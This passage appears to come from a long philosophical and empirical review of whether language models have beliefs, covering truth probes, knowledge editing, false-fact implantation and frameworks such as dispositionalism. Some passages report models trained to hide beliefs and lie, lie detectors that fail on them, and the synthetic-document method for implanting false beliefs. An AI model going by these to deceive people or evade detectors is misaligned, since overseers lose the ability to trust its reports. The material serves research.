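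Researchers have since fixed the probes' failure with "not". *Truth is Universal* proposed a classifier that sorted simple true and false statements, including negated ones, with 94 per cent accuracy. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), this kind of classifier works on the twelfth layer of Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, and a linear probe separates truth from falsehood best in the early and middle layers. LLaMA 30b's activations may therefore have contained the information about negated sentences that the earlier probes missed.

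Levinstein and Herrmann had a more general worry, which better training sentences cannot fully remove. A researcher can label a sentence true or false only if its truth is settled. Among settled sentences, the true ones are nearly always the ones that are widely believed, easy to check online and found in textbooks. A probe that had learned to detect one of these other properties instead of truth would do very well in tests but fail on disputed questions, where people most want a lie detector. Levinstein and Herrmann compared this to a classifier that tells cows from camels by the grass in the background and so calls a cow on a beach a camel.

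### Information that a model uses

Levinstein and Herrmann used an example to show that a probe could be accurate without revealing a model's beliefs. A man forecasts share prices by listening to his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. His forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what his uncle says, but they are not what his uncle believes. The uncle buys shares based on his own forecasts, not his nephew's. Similarly, a probe's output reveals what a model believes only if the model itself uses the information that the output is based on.

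The best-known test of this uses Othello, a game in which players take turns to place black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board and each move can turn over several of the opponent's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The moves it predicted were usually legal. They then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

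Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), explain why this does not yet show that the model keeps track of the board. The model's activations might record only the moves so far. A sufficiently powerful probe could then learn the rules of Othello during its own training and compute the position from those moves, even if the model itself does not represent the board.

Li and colleagues ruled this out by changing the activations. Suppose, to simplify, that one number is 1 when a certain square is black, 0 when it is empty and −1 when it is white. If the experimenters change a 1 to −1 and the model then predicts moves that would be legal with a white disc there, the model must be using that number to keep track of the square. This is roughly what happened, even when no real game could reach the altered position. Goldstein and Levinstein mention later evidence that some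 of the model's success comes from a collection of rules of thumb alongside its record of the board.

In work on much larger models, it is still hard to tell whether a probe reads an answer from the model or works it out itself. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes using probes to read answers to multiple-choice questions from the activations of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. A linear probe was right 31.9 per cent of the time, and a more powerful probe, which could also select which parts of the text to use, was right 88.0 per cent. When the researchers trained the more powerful probe on random labels, it scored 28.2 per cent, which they took as a sign that it was reading the answers rather than working them out. This is weak evidence, because random labels contain nothing that a probe could learn and apply to new questions, so even a probe that could solve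 the questions by itself would score poorly in this test.

### Four standards for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes that a state inside a model is belief-like to the extent that it meets four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

A state is accurate if it marks mostly true sentences as true, on subjects where the model ought to know. The probes on LLaMA met this standard for scientific facts but not for negated ones. Herrmann and Levinstein want accuracy because a model's true beliefs should help to explain why it performs so well, and they compare the criterion to Davidson's principle of charity. They admit that for a model trained only on falsehoods, it would be fairer to ask whether its beliefs were reasonable, but they prefer accuracy because it is much easier to test. This is sensible for an experimenter, but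 it makes the criterion a test of when it is useful to ascribe beliefs to a system, which is not obviously the same as when the system has them.

Coherence requires the state to classify sentences with the same meaning alike, and to work for compound sentences as well as simple ones. It should classify "Paris is in France and Proust was French" the same way when the two halves are swapped, and it should give opposite classifications to "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". The probe that responded to the word "not" fails this requirement, although its loss was nearly zero, because it would classify both "Two is smaller than seven" and "Two is larger than seven" as true.

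Uniformity is the requirement that a model represent truth in the same way whatever the subject. A model would meet it if one direction separated true from false sentences about both cities and plants. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction could differ even between plain and negated sentences about cities, which is evidence against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that many accounts of belief don't require uniformity, and say they include it because a representation of truth that varied by subject would be useless to the people looking for it. A person's beliefs about cities might involve different parts of the brain from her beliefs about arithmetic, but we wouldn't conclude from this that she had no beliefs.

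The uncle's case fails only the last criterion, use. In a case that passes, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper. An experimenter then shifts its activations so that it treats "Umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and it recommends the newspaper. Marks and Tegmark ran a simpler version of this test. They asked a model whether a sentence was true, shifted its activations along the direction they had found, and checked whether its answer got worse.

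It is hard to test whether a model uses an internal representation as a belief. If an experimenter changes a model's internal representation of a noun from plural to singular, she knows that the model should then predict "is" instead of "are". But what a model should do with a belief depends on its other internal states. Chisholm and Geach made the same objection to Ryle, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept it for language models. A model trying to deceive would benefit from true beliefs just as an honest one would, but its output would look very different.

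### Tests on newer models

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four criteria to a range of models that generate text one token after another. They trained linear probes, with controls, on activations from two places. One was the residual stream, the running list of numbers for each token to which every layer adds. The other was the output of single attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. The results were as follows:

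- Accuracy: large models showed strong sensitivity to truth.
- Use: shifting the activations along a probe's direction reliably changed what the models went on to do.
- Coherence: this was moderate in all the models.
- Uniformity: probes that had trained on varied subjects found directions that stayed the same from one subject to another.

The results were particularly good for the attention heads, which fits *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), where probes on attention heads consistently outperformed probes on whole-layer outputs. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts, such as an undemanding functionalism.

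That is the most favourable result so far, and goes well beyond what anyone could show in 2023. Its weak point is the finding on coherence, because conflicting verdicts leave it unclear what a model believes. The result on uniformity is also partly due to the method. Training a probe on many subjects selects for a direction that works for all of them, and finding one does not show that the model relies on it more than on directions that work for a single subject.

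The evidence that a model uses an internal representation is more convincing when shifting the representation changes several kinds of behaviour, as a change of belief would. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) examined when a model takes back an answer it has just given. Models stood by answers that their activations marked as correct and took back those marked as incorrect, even where the mark was wrong. Shifting the activations towards "incorrect" made the models take back many more answers. It also made them more likely to add information that could serve as a check, such as the birthplace of the person they had named. A tendency to write the word "wrong" would not explain this second change. Because the marks predicted behaviour even when they were mistaken, they look more like beliefs than like a record of the facts.

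Probes have also done badly in other recent tests. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters who reject well-known facts, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 of their answers. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to pick out the false answers. The probes did worst when the true and false answers came from the same character, which suggests that part of their success elsewhere came from detecting the role rather than the falsehood. It isn't obvious what a good probe should find here. If the model's activations follow what the conspiracy theorist would accept, they behave like the last column of the table about Tom. One could say that the model has temporarily taken on the character's beliefs, or that it represents what such a person would say without believing it.

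Testing a lie detector properly requires a model known to believe the opposite of what it says. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hide something and confirmed their hidden beliefs from the reasoning they wrote before answering. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion weights that had only been given instructions or incentives to lie, four kinds of detector worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, every detector that relied on activations or word probabilities did much worse. Only a detector that read the written reasoning still did well, scoring 0.82, where guessing would score 0.5. Cooney notes that this detector had an advantage, because he had used the same kind of reasoning to confirm the beliefs. He concludes that present detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

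Cooney had to use his models' writing to establish what they believed before he could judge the probes. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that interpretability depends on behavioural evidence in general, and that methods for looking inside a model are too fragile to settle such questions without it. The 2023 critique has also changed practice. For instance, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites it as a reason to judge probes mainly on material unlike their training data.

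### Whether activations represent the world

Truth is only one thing that a model might represent. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models represent anything outside the text, and collect five conditions from philosophers' theories of representation:

- An internal state must carry information about the world, as smoke carries information about fire.
- It must help cause what the system does.
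- It must do so in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning.
- The relations among such states must mirror the relations among the things they stand for, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground.
- The states must have come to carry their information through some process of selection, as evolution selected the magnets in Dretske's bacteria.

They argue that language models meet all five. Othello-GPT illustrates the first two. Researchers at Anthropic traced the steps between input and output in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that states for possible rhymes were active before the model began the line that would end in one. They also found that many of the same internal features were active for a concept whether it appeared in English, French or Chinese.

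For the third condition, they cite a small network that learned to add numbers the way one adds hours on a clock. During training, it first memorised the examples, then switched to placing the numbers around a circle and adding the angles. Other evidence on this condition is mixed. Models that have learned that A is B may fail to complete "B is", and a 2024 study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that models could do well on standard tests even though their representations of the world were much less coherent than their answers suggested.

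The fourth condition bears on an old objection that a system which has learned only from words cannot have states about rainbows or hammers. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, which was trained only on text, examples pairing the names of reds with the three numbers a computer uses to specify a colour. GPT-3 could then match names to numbers for blues. The examples could only have helped if GPT-3 already represented how blues are related to reds. Similarly, Wes Gurnee and Tegmark found that linear probes could place cities and landmarks on a map using the activations of Llama 2.

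Goldstein and Levinstein think the objection from lack of senses fails, and these experiments show that text contains a great deal of the world's structure. But structure alone does not determine what a state is about. A map of an island without names might fit another island of the same shape equally well. In the colour experiment, the examples that connected GPT-3's names to particular colours were also text, and the numbers stand for colours only because people have built screens that respond to them.

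Other philosophers have tried to supply the missing connection. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, who hold that a concept's role among other concepts is enough to give it meaning, and Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, who hold that a model's words can refer to things because of how other people used them. Nora can refer to Aristotle in this second way, since a long chain of speakers and writers is her only connection with him. But she can see and touch many other things, and she intends to use the name as others do. Someone who doubts that a language model means anything will also doubt that it has that intention.

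A second objection is that models are "stochastic parrots", a phrase Emily Bender and colleagues used in 2021 for systems that stitch together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan argued the following year that a bare language model, which only predicts what comes next, knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda only in the figurative sense in which Wikipedia does. Goldstein and Levinstein reject the objection, as Levinstein and Herrmann did earlier. They argue that it commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, which is to infer that a system lacks an ability because its workings can be described in simpler terms. Natural selection favors only traits that help animals leave descendants, yet it produced animals that track what is true, because this helped them survive. Tracking what is true might likewise help a model predict text. Wikipedia,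 unlike Othello-GPT, makes no use of the information it contains.

This defeats the claim that a text predictor could not have beliefs, but it gives less support to the claim that models do have them. An animal that is wrong about where a cliff ends can fall off it, but a language model in its first stage of training is penalized only for mispredicting what people write, which includes many falsehoods. Burns and colleagues make the same point in explaining why a model that imitates text may learn common misconceptions. For much of what a model reads, it can predict the text better by tracking what that sort of author would say than by tracking the truth.

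The same difficulty affects the selection condition. In Othello, the two policies coincide because the board position determines which moves are legal. Where they differ, a state shaped by training may have the function of indicating what people say rather than what is true. Later training that rewards correct answers reduces this gap, but only where the answers can be checked.

### Changing a fact in the weights

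If a model has standing beliefs, the place to look for them is its weights. Ramsey, Stich and Garon had expected to find no separate record of any fact there. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues tried to find such records and rewrite them.

They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They then added random noise to the numbers representing "The Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less probable, and restored the model's original activations at one layer and token at a time. Restoring them in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, raised the probability of "Seattle" the most. They concluded that the parts of those layers that process each token separately look up facts about the thing named.

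In such a part, a grid of weights W turns one list of numbers, k, into another, Wk. If k stands for the Eiffel Tower, then Wk should contain what the model has stored about it. To make the model put the tower in Rome, Meng and colleagues first worked out which list v would lead it to answer "Rome". They then replaced W with

W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ,

where u is a list of numbers chosen so that u · k = 1. It follows that W′k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v, as they wanted. For any other list k′, the output changes by (v − Wk)(u · k′), so they chose u to keep u · k′ small for the lists that the model usually produces. Suppose that k and u are both (1, 0). A landmark whose list is (0, 1) is then unaffected, while one whose list is (0.6, 0.8) gets 0.6 of the change that was meant for the Eiffel Tower.

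The edited models usually gave the new answer to reworded questions as well, and their answers about other subjects mostly stayed the same, even though the edit may alter every number in the grid. This supports those critics of Ramsey, Stich and Garon who had said that a network might contain separate records that no one could see.

Changing a model's answer by editing a layer does not show that the layer stored the original fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues compared how strongly the tracing method pointed to a layer with how well an edit to that layer worked. Across many facts, they found almost no connection, and they could often change a fact by editing layers where tracing had not located it. Tracing and editing seem to provide different information, and neither shows where a model stores a belief.

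In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Roi Cohen and colleagues found that edits also often failed to spread as a change of belief should, at least with the methods they tested. If a model learns that Jack is John's son, for example, it should also name John's other children as Jack's siblings. Someone who stores beliefs as sentences may also correct one and overlook related ones, as the hiker did with her mountain and coast, but she can usually correct the rest when asked.

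Cohen and colleagues found that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing the model's weights. The same models could therefore draw many of the fact's consequences when the prompt included it. Editing may have done little more than change how they completed certain sentences, much as someone who has moved house may give the new address correctly but still drive to the old one. The models may hold what they learned in their original training quite differently. More recently, researchers have implanted facts by training models on many documents that take those facts for granted, which is closer to how the models learned everything else.

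## Whether language models behave as believers do (2023–2026)

Rudolfo's clients need only watch him and ask him questions to find out what he believes about tax returns. A dispositionalist can treat a language model the same way. Both he and an interpretationist should look for answers that stay the same when the questions are reworded or the model is pressured, lead to further conclusions, and guide what the model does as well as what it says. Nora's answers about the last train meet the same tests.

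### Sixteen questions about one patient

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* describes a test that combined reworded questions with choices about what to do. The researchers gave models the records of real patients and asked about chronic kidney disease in sixteen ways. Some prompts asked how likely the disease was. Others asked whether to test the patient, offered a bet on the disease, or stated how much worse it would be to miss a case than to test a healthy person. The researchers did the same with transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify the secret werewolf among them, and with social science experiments, where the models had to forecast the results. They used 500 cases of each kind.

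Prompts that look different can call for the same decision. Suppose a bet wins 2 if a patient is ill and loses 1 if she is not. If *p* is the probability that she is ill, the bet is worth taking when 2*p* is more than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/3. The threshold for ordering a test is also 1/3 if missing a case is twice as bad as testing a healthy person. A model that gives the disease a 50 per cent probability should therefore take the bet and order the test.

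The researchers supposed that one number, z, represents the model's degree of belief that a given patient is ill. For prompts with a threshold τ, they assumed that the probability P of the model acting is given by

logit(P) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)], where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)).

Here β measures how strongly the belief guides the choice, and α measures any general tendency to act. If τ is 1/3, α is 0 and β is 3, the model acts with probability 0.89 when z is 0.5 and 0.11 when z is 0.2. If β is only 0.5, the probabilities are 0.59 and 0.41, so the belief hardly affects what the model does. The researchers needed a restriction like this because a single number with enough decimal places could encode any pattern of answers.

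The researchers estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put roughly 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions stayed accurate when they fitted the formula to two subjects and applied it to the third. Weaker models were much less predictable. Some gave answers that seemed to clash, such as putting an event at 60 per cent but refusing a bet on it at 2 to 1. But one underlying estimate could sometimes explain both answers if the model was using the wrong threshold.

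This is good evidence that the best models' judgments about a case agree with each other and with their choices, at least when the choices are hypothetical. But the experiment does not show that models have standing beliefs like Nora's, because every prompt contained the patient's details and a model could have worked out its estimate from scratch each time.

A model's stated probability might also differ from whatever guides its decisions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis in one conversation and for a decision about the same patient in another. Suppose a model gives a probability of 30 per cent for each of 200 patients and orders treatment for 100 of them. If 40 of those 100 turn out to have the disease, but only 20 of the others do, its decisions reflected something about the patients that its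 stated probabilities left out. Yamin and colleagues found such discrepancies across four medical settings, but they were small for the strongest models.

Unlike Ramsey's crossroads formula, their method does not require knowing in advance what the model wants. This helps because models may not want what their users tell them to want. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a related study in which models tended to revert to their own preferences when a user had specified different ones. A model may therefore refuse a good bet because it has an unexpected goal rather than an unexpected belief.

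### From "A is B" to "B is A"

Anyone who believes that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother can normally say who her son is. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that language models often could not reverse a fact in this way. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. The researchers also trained models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When asked who composed it, the models were no more likely to give his name than a random one.

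The models could reverse such a sentence if it was in the prompt, so they had the necessary logic. Training had apparently taught them to get from the name to the description but not the reverse. Later work fits this explanation. In 2024, Olga Golovneva and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by training models on text backwards as well as forwards. In 2025, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that models generally handled reversals better when the facts were in the prompt than when the models had learned them in training. Adding inferences from the facts to the training material also helped.

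People also remember things best in the order they learned them, and find it hard, for example, to recite the alphabet backwards. But someone who had studied the sentence about Hawthorne would at least find his name more familiar than a random one. On a dispositional account, a model that can answer in only one direction has some of a believer's dispositions.

### Cakes at 450 degrees

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to give models false beliefs and measured how deep these were, meaning how much they behaved like knowledge from the model's original training. They used 24 false facts and, in most experiments, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible news, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. Others were technical, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible, such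 as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of implanting a fact:

- Prompting. Another model wrote 20 prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the most effective.
- Editing. The researchers broke the false story into single-sentence claims and changed the model's weights directly, with a newer method of the kind that had moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome.
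- Training on invented documents. A model wrote some 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other texts from a world in which the fact was true. The researchers then trained Llama on these and on 40,000 ordinary web pages.

One of the false facts was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. To see whether a model used it, the researchers asked for things like code for a smart oven. They also asked about safety rules in commercial bakeries, without mentioning the baking temperature, and for rough estimates such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out.

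To challenge the belief, they warned the model that it had just been trained on something false and told it to answer from common sense and first principles. They asked it to find the mistakes in a text that assumed the false fact. They also had it debate another model, which spent four turns pointing out contradictions. They then used probes to check whether the model represented the false fact as it represented true ones.

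| Test | Prompting | Editing | Invented documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the fact in tasks and inferences | Mostly | Rarely | Mostly |
| Keeps to it under pressure | Often gives it up | Often gives it up | Mostly, unless it is very implausible |
| An ordinary truth probe classes it as true | Mostly | Rarely | Mostly |
| A stricter probe cannot tell it from a true fact | No | No | Only for the most plausible facts |

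For the stricter probe, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and added 20 true facts that it already knew. They trained the probe to separate true from false on 59 of these facts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact. The probe caught most of the false facts. But when the model had learned them from documents, the probe missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Even where the probe succeeded, the model may not have disbelieved the fact. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected those words instead.

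Prompting scored well on the ordinary probe, although prompted models often abandoned the false fact when someone challenged them. This is a reason to distrust such a probe as a test of belief. A person playing along with a story may also draw the right conclusions from it until someone asks what she really thinks.

Longer reasoning did not remove the beliefs that models had acquired from documents. Slocum and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-32B, reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. In one case, its reasoning included the usual advice of 350°F, but it still chose 450°F. The belief about gravity was less secure. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Schwitzgebel would presumably call this an in-between belief, like Juliet's.

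The tests of inference are a little weaker than they look because the researchers wrote each false fact into a detailed story with supporting evidence and consequences. A model may therefore have read some of its later conclusions in the story rather than inferred them. But this can hardly explain all of them. For example, a model taught the false law of gravity also changed its estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars.

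### Trained to believe the prompt

Training a model on thousands of documents for each new fact takes a lot of compute. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe whatever fact appeared in a marked field of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact in the field before each document. They then tested it on false facts it had not seen in training. One was that New York is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and one task was to plan a visit to Canada's capital with the altitude in mind.

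An answer counted as belief only if the model relied on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and to 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

The belief was less robust under pressure. In one test, the researchers asked the model whether the false fact was accurate. They then said that reliable sources disagreed and asked whether it was sure. Finally, they told it that authoritative references stated the opposite and that it should correct itself. The model passed only if it asserted the fact both at the start and at the end. It did better than the original model with the same prompt, but worse than models trained on documents about that one fact.

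The model's score rose after further training that rewarded it for using the fact without mentioning the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger point out that this may have taught it to stop mentioning the prompt without changing what it believed. They therefore also looked at the activations in its middle layers, using a method that translates activations into the words they make the model more likely to produce. When the prompt contained a false fact, this method turned up words such as "false" and "wrong" in the original model, but hardly any such words in the trained one.

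A dispositionalist can share their worry without agreeing that belief is something inside the model. Just as the Muscovite of 1937 could pass for a supporter of the purges without being one, a model trained on a test of belief may behave like a believer in that test and differently elsewhere. To tell whether it has the belief, one has to observe it in situations that the training did not cover.

Document training can also change more than the intended belief. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional. Models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things from fictional ones, while the model trained to believe its prompt kept most of this ability. Some of what looks like a deep belief may therefore be general credulity.

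### Playing games and writing code

Most of these experiments measure models' written answers to questions. On an interpretationist view, a system's beliefs must help explain how it gets what it wants. Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models' actions meet this condition.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models can act, even though they only produce text. They say that some models control robot arms, and that a person who could act only by typing would still have beliefs. They also cite a 2024 study by Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues in which chatbots played the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. ChatGPT-3 tended to make more generous offers after playing the responder. ChatGPT-4 did not, but it asked for a smaller share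 as responder after playing the proposer.

Coding agents are better evidence. They divide a task into parts, edit several files, run tests, and try something else when a plan fails. If such an agent opens a particular file, a natural explanation is that it believes the bug is there and wants to fix it.

Goldstein and Levinstein mention some reasons for caution. A user sets the agent's goals, and many agents begin each session with no memory of the last. Neither point seems decisive, since an accountant also works towards goals that her clients set, and the patient HM, who could form no new memories of facts, still had beliefs about the conversation he was in. A small change to a prompt can greatly change how a model behaves, which is more worrying. If the model's apparent goals are a mix left by different stages of training and different instructions, it may have no consistent set of desires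 that its beliefs could help satisfy.

One possible reply is that each conversation involves a different agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that the model has one steady aim, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes pursues it by writing things it does not believe. The second reply needs independent evidence of what the model believes, since otherwise it could explain away any inconsistency. The sixteen-question experiment supports a simpler answer, that the most capable models are more stable than critics supposed, at least on problems of that kind.

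### Full belief, belief* and role play

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in 2025 that systems such as ChatGPT have beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, rather than from a theory of mind or a description of the network. As in the quick argument about the capital of France, they infer that ChatGPT knows things because it answers questions, and that it has beliefs because it knows things. They add that anything that acts has intentions. They do not think ChatGPT's mistakes count against their conclusion, since people make mistakes too.

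*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends the more modest view that everyday practice gives us some reason to ascribe beliefs and desires to language models, as long as we understand these states in an undemanding way. Further evidence could overturn that reason, and ascribing consciousness requires more caution.

The experiments with false facts show why it isn't enough to observe that a model answers questions. A prompted model and a model trained on documents could both answer that cakes bake at 450°F, but one was much more likely to abandon this claim when challenged. Cappelen and Dever can reply that we also learn what people believe by questioning them further. But then the case for ascribing a particular belief depends on the results of that questioning.

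In *How We Will Decide that Large Language Models Have Beliefs* (2023), Schwitzgebel introduces the term "belief*" to discuss such results without implying that models are conscious. Roughly, a model believes* a claim if it consistently affirms the claim when asked, often brings it up when relevant, rarely denies it, and draws the obvious conclusions from it. At the time, he thought GPT-4 perhaps believed* that Paris is the capital of France. When he suggested Nice, it corrected him, and it could recommend places for a tourist who wanted to avoid the capital. It did not believe* that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, because its answers about this were inconsistent.

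In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel applies his dispositional account of belief to robots. He uses an asterisk, as in "believe\*", to mark a sense of the word that leaves out experience, and he expects people to drop it. If household robots become common, their owners will want to say that one robot knows what is behind a door and another does not, and few will add the qualification. This prediction about how people will use the word is plausible, but someone who thinks that feeling surprise is part of believing can accept it and still say that robots only believe\*.

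In 2024, Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street raised a different doubt about degrees of belief. They held that scientists who ascribe degrees of confidence to a model mean it literally, and that models may well have such states, but that the methods for measuring them may not work. Researchers ask the model how confident it is, ask it the same question many times and count the answers, or look at the probabilities it gives to the next token. These methods can disagree. For example, a model that is certain of an answer may divide its probability between two ways of phrasing it. The sixteen-question experiment partly addresses this doubt, because it does not treat any single response as the belief. In that experiment, the most capable models' stated probabilities were fairly good measures of the probability underlying their other answers.

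In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan warned that words like "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. The following year, he and two colleagues proposed that a chatbot plays a role. They described a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is supposed to think of an object and the user tries to guess it. If the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object. It never settled on one, although the character it was playing would have had one in mind from the start.

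Training on human writing is a good explanation of some of language models' odd behaviour. When Anthropic had a copy of its model Claude run a small vending business in its office, the model claimed to have visited an address in person, and planned to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It need not have believed it had a body to do this, because its training text was full of people who have one.

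### Three frameworks

Henry Shevlin's philosophy paper *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) compares the role-play view with two alternatives. One is that language models are mindless machines, and that talk of their beliefs is false and out of place. Defenders of this view often argue that next-word prediction or matrix multiplication explains everything a model does. Shevlin objects, much as Millière and Buckner do in criticizing the redescription fallacy, that a simpler description of a system does not rule out a psychological one.

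Shevlin thinks this argument still contains an important point, that some mental terms depend on how a system works inside. People with aphantasia report no mental images, yet many can judge whether two drawings show the same object from different angles. We say that they do this without imagery, not that they have a different kind of imagery. Pain and nausea may also depend on particular mechanisms. Shevlin suggests that "belief" is more like "boredom", a term we can apply mainly by looking at what something does.

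He has two objections to the claim that chatbots merely play roles. The practical one is that companies design companion chatbots to make users forget they are talking to a character. The theoretical one is that an actor who plays an angry man has real beliefs and intentions, which explain why the performance is convincing. If a chatbot has none, something else must explain why we can predict what it does so well by treating it as a character with beliefs.

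A defender can answer that the people who wrote the training text supplied the beliefs. Shevlin compares this to a game in which several people add to a drawing without seeing most of the others' work, and produce a recognisable figure that nobody planned. He thinks this suits early models, whose personalities were inconsistent. It is less convincing for assistants that keep a consistent character while they search the web, take in new information and work with other programs.

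Shevlin therefore favours treating language models as minimal cognitive agents, with beliefs and desires but perhaps little else. He suggests that an attitude can be more or less like a belief in several respects, such as how it responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other beliefs, and how much feeling goes with it. Human beliefs vary in these respects too. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a relative, but often do not ask where the real relative is. A chess computer has something like beliefs about one game, whereas a language model can combine information from almost any subject. This graded view fits the experimental results better than a simple yes or no, but it does not settle how belief-like a state must be to count as a belief.

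### Who the believer would be

If extra training of Llama produces a belief that cakes bake at 450°F, it is not obvious who or what holds that belief. The computer scientist Bryan Wilder lists three candidates: the network, the network with a particular set of standing instructions, and the network together with a whole conversation.

The network seems the best candidate for what believes the facts learned in training, because those facts affect every conversation it has. But Grace Helton argued in 2018 that a person believes something only if she can give it up in response to strong evidence, and a network's weights usually stay fixed while people talk to it. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model does respond to evidence within a conversation. A model could therefore have occurrent beliefs under Helton's argument, even if it could not have standing ones. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language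 Models* found that a model's degree of belief could change considerably while it reasoned about a case, so one conversation may involve a belief that others with the same network do not.

A language model playing a conspiracy theorist may answer consistently enough for an onlooker to ascribe the theorist's beliefs to it. But if the user can end the performance with a single instruction, the model also has dispositions that no real conspiracy theorist has. The personality that a company trains into its assistant is much harder to remove, so it is more reasonable to treat that personality's opinions as beliefs.

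Agents with written memory are a separate case. In Smallville, the program used the language model to rate the importance of each memory in a resident's file, choose those relevant to the situation, draw general conclusions and write a plan for the day. All the residents ran on the same model, but before the invitations went out, only the host's file mentioned her Valentine's Day party. Her belief about the party therefore could not have belonged to the shared model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identify it with the sentence in her file, which gave her the right dispositions, much as Otto's notebook did for him.

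The sentence could guide her only because the network had already learned what parties are and how people organise them. It seems best to say that the believer was the whole agent, file and network together. On a dispositional view, a belief belongs to whatever has the relevant dispositions, which may be a network, a single conversation or an agent.

### What each theory implies

| Theory of belief | What it requires | Evidence | Verdict on current systems |
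|---|---|---|---|
| Representationalism | An inner state that stands for how things are and plays the role of a belief in reasoning and action | Probes find states that track truth, and changing them changes behaviour, but they are only moderately coherent | Some beliefs, on undemanding versions; uncertain on Fodor's |
| Dispositionalism without experience | Readiness to act and reason as a believer would | The best models' judgments and choices fit together, and plausible implanted facts survive challenge | Yes for steady cases; in between for many others |
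| Dispositionalism with experience | The same, and a readiness to feel surprise and the like | Tests of behaviour do not show whether models feel anything | Borderline at most if they have no experiences; otherwise open |
| Dennett's interpretationism | Behaviour that ascribing beliefs and desires predicts better than simpler descriptions do | One degree of belief predicts many answers, and coding agents pursue plans, but goals can shift with the prompt | Yes for capable agents on many tasks; open for others |
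| Davidson's interpretationism | Language, and the concept of a mistake | Models use language and sometimes retract errors, which may not require that concept | Open |
| Lewis' functionalism | States that together fill most of the roles of belief, desire, perception and feeling | Some states act like beliefs, but the evidence for desires is weaker and for feelings weaker still | Open |
| Belief as a standing among people who give reasons | Commitments that the believer can answer for | Models give reasons when asked, but these experiments do not test whether anyone can hold them responsible | Not settled by tests of behaviour alone |

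## Brandom on answering for what one says, and whether language models qualify (1983–2026)
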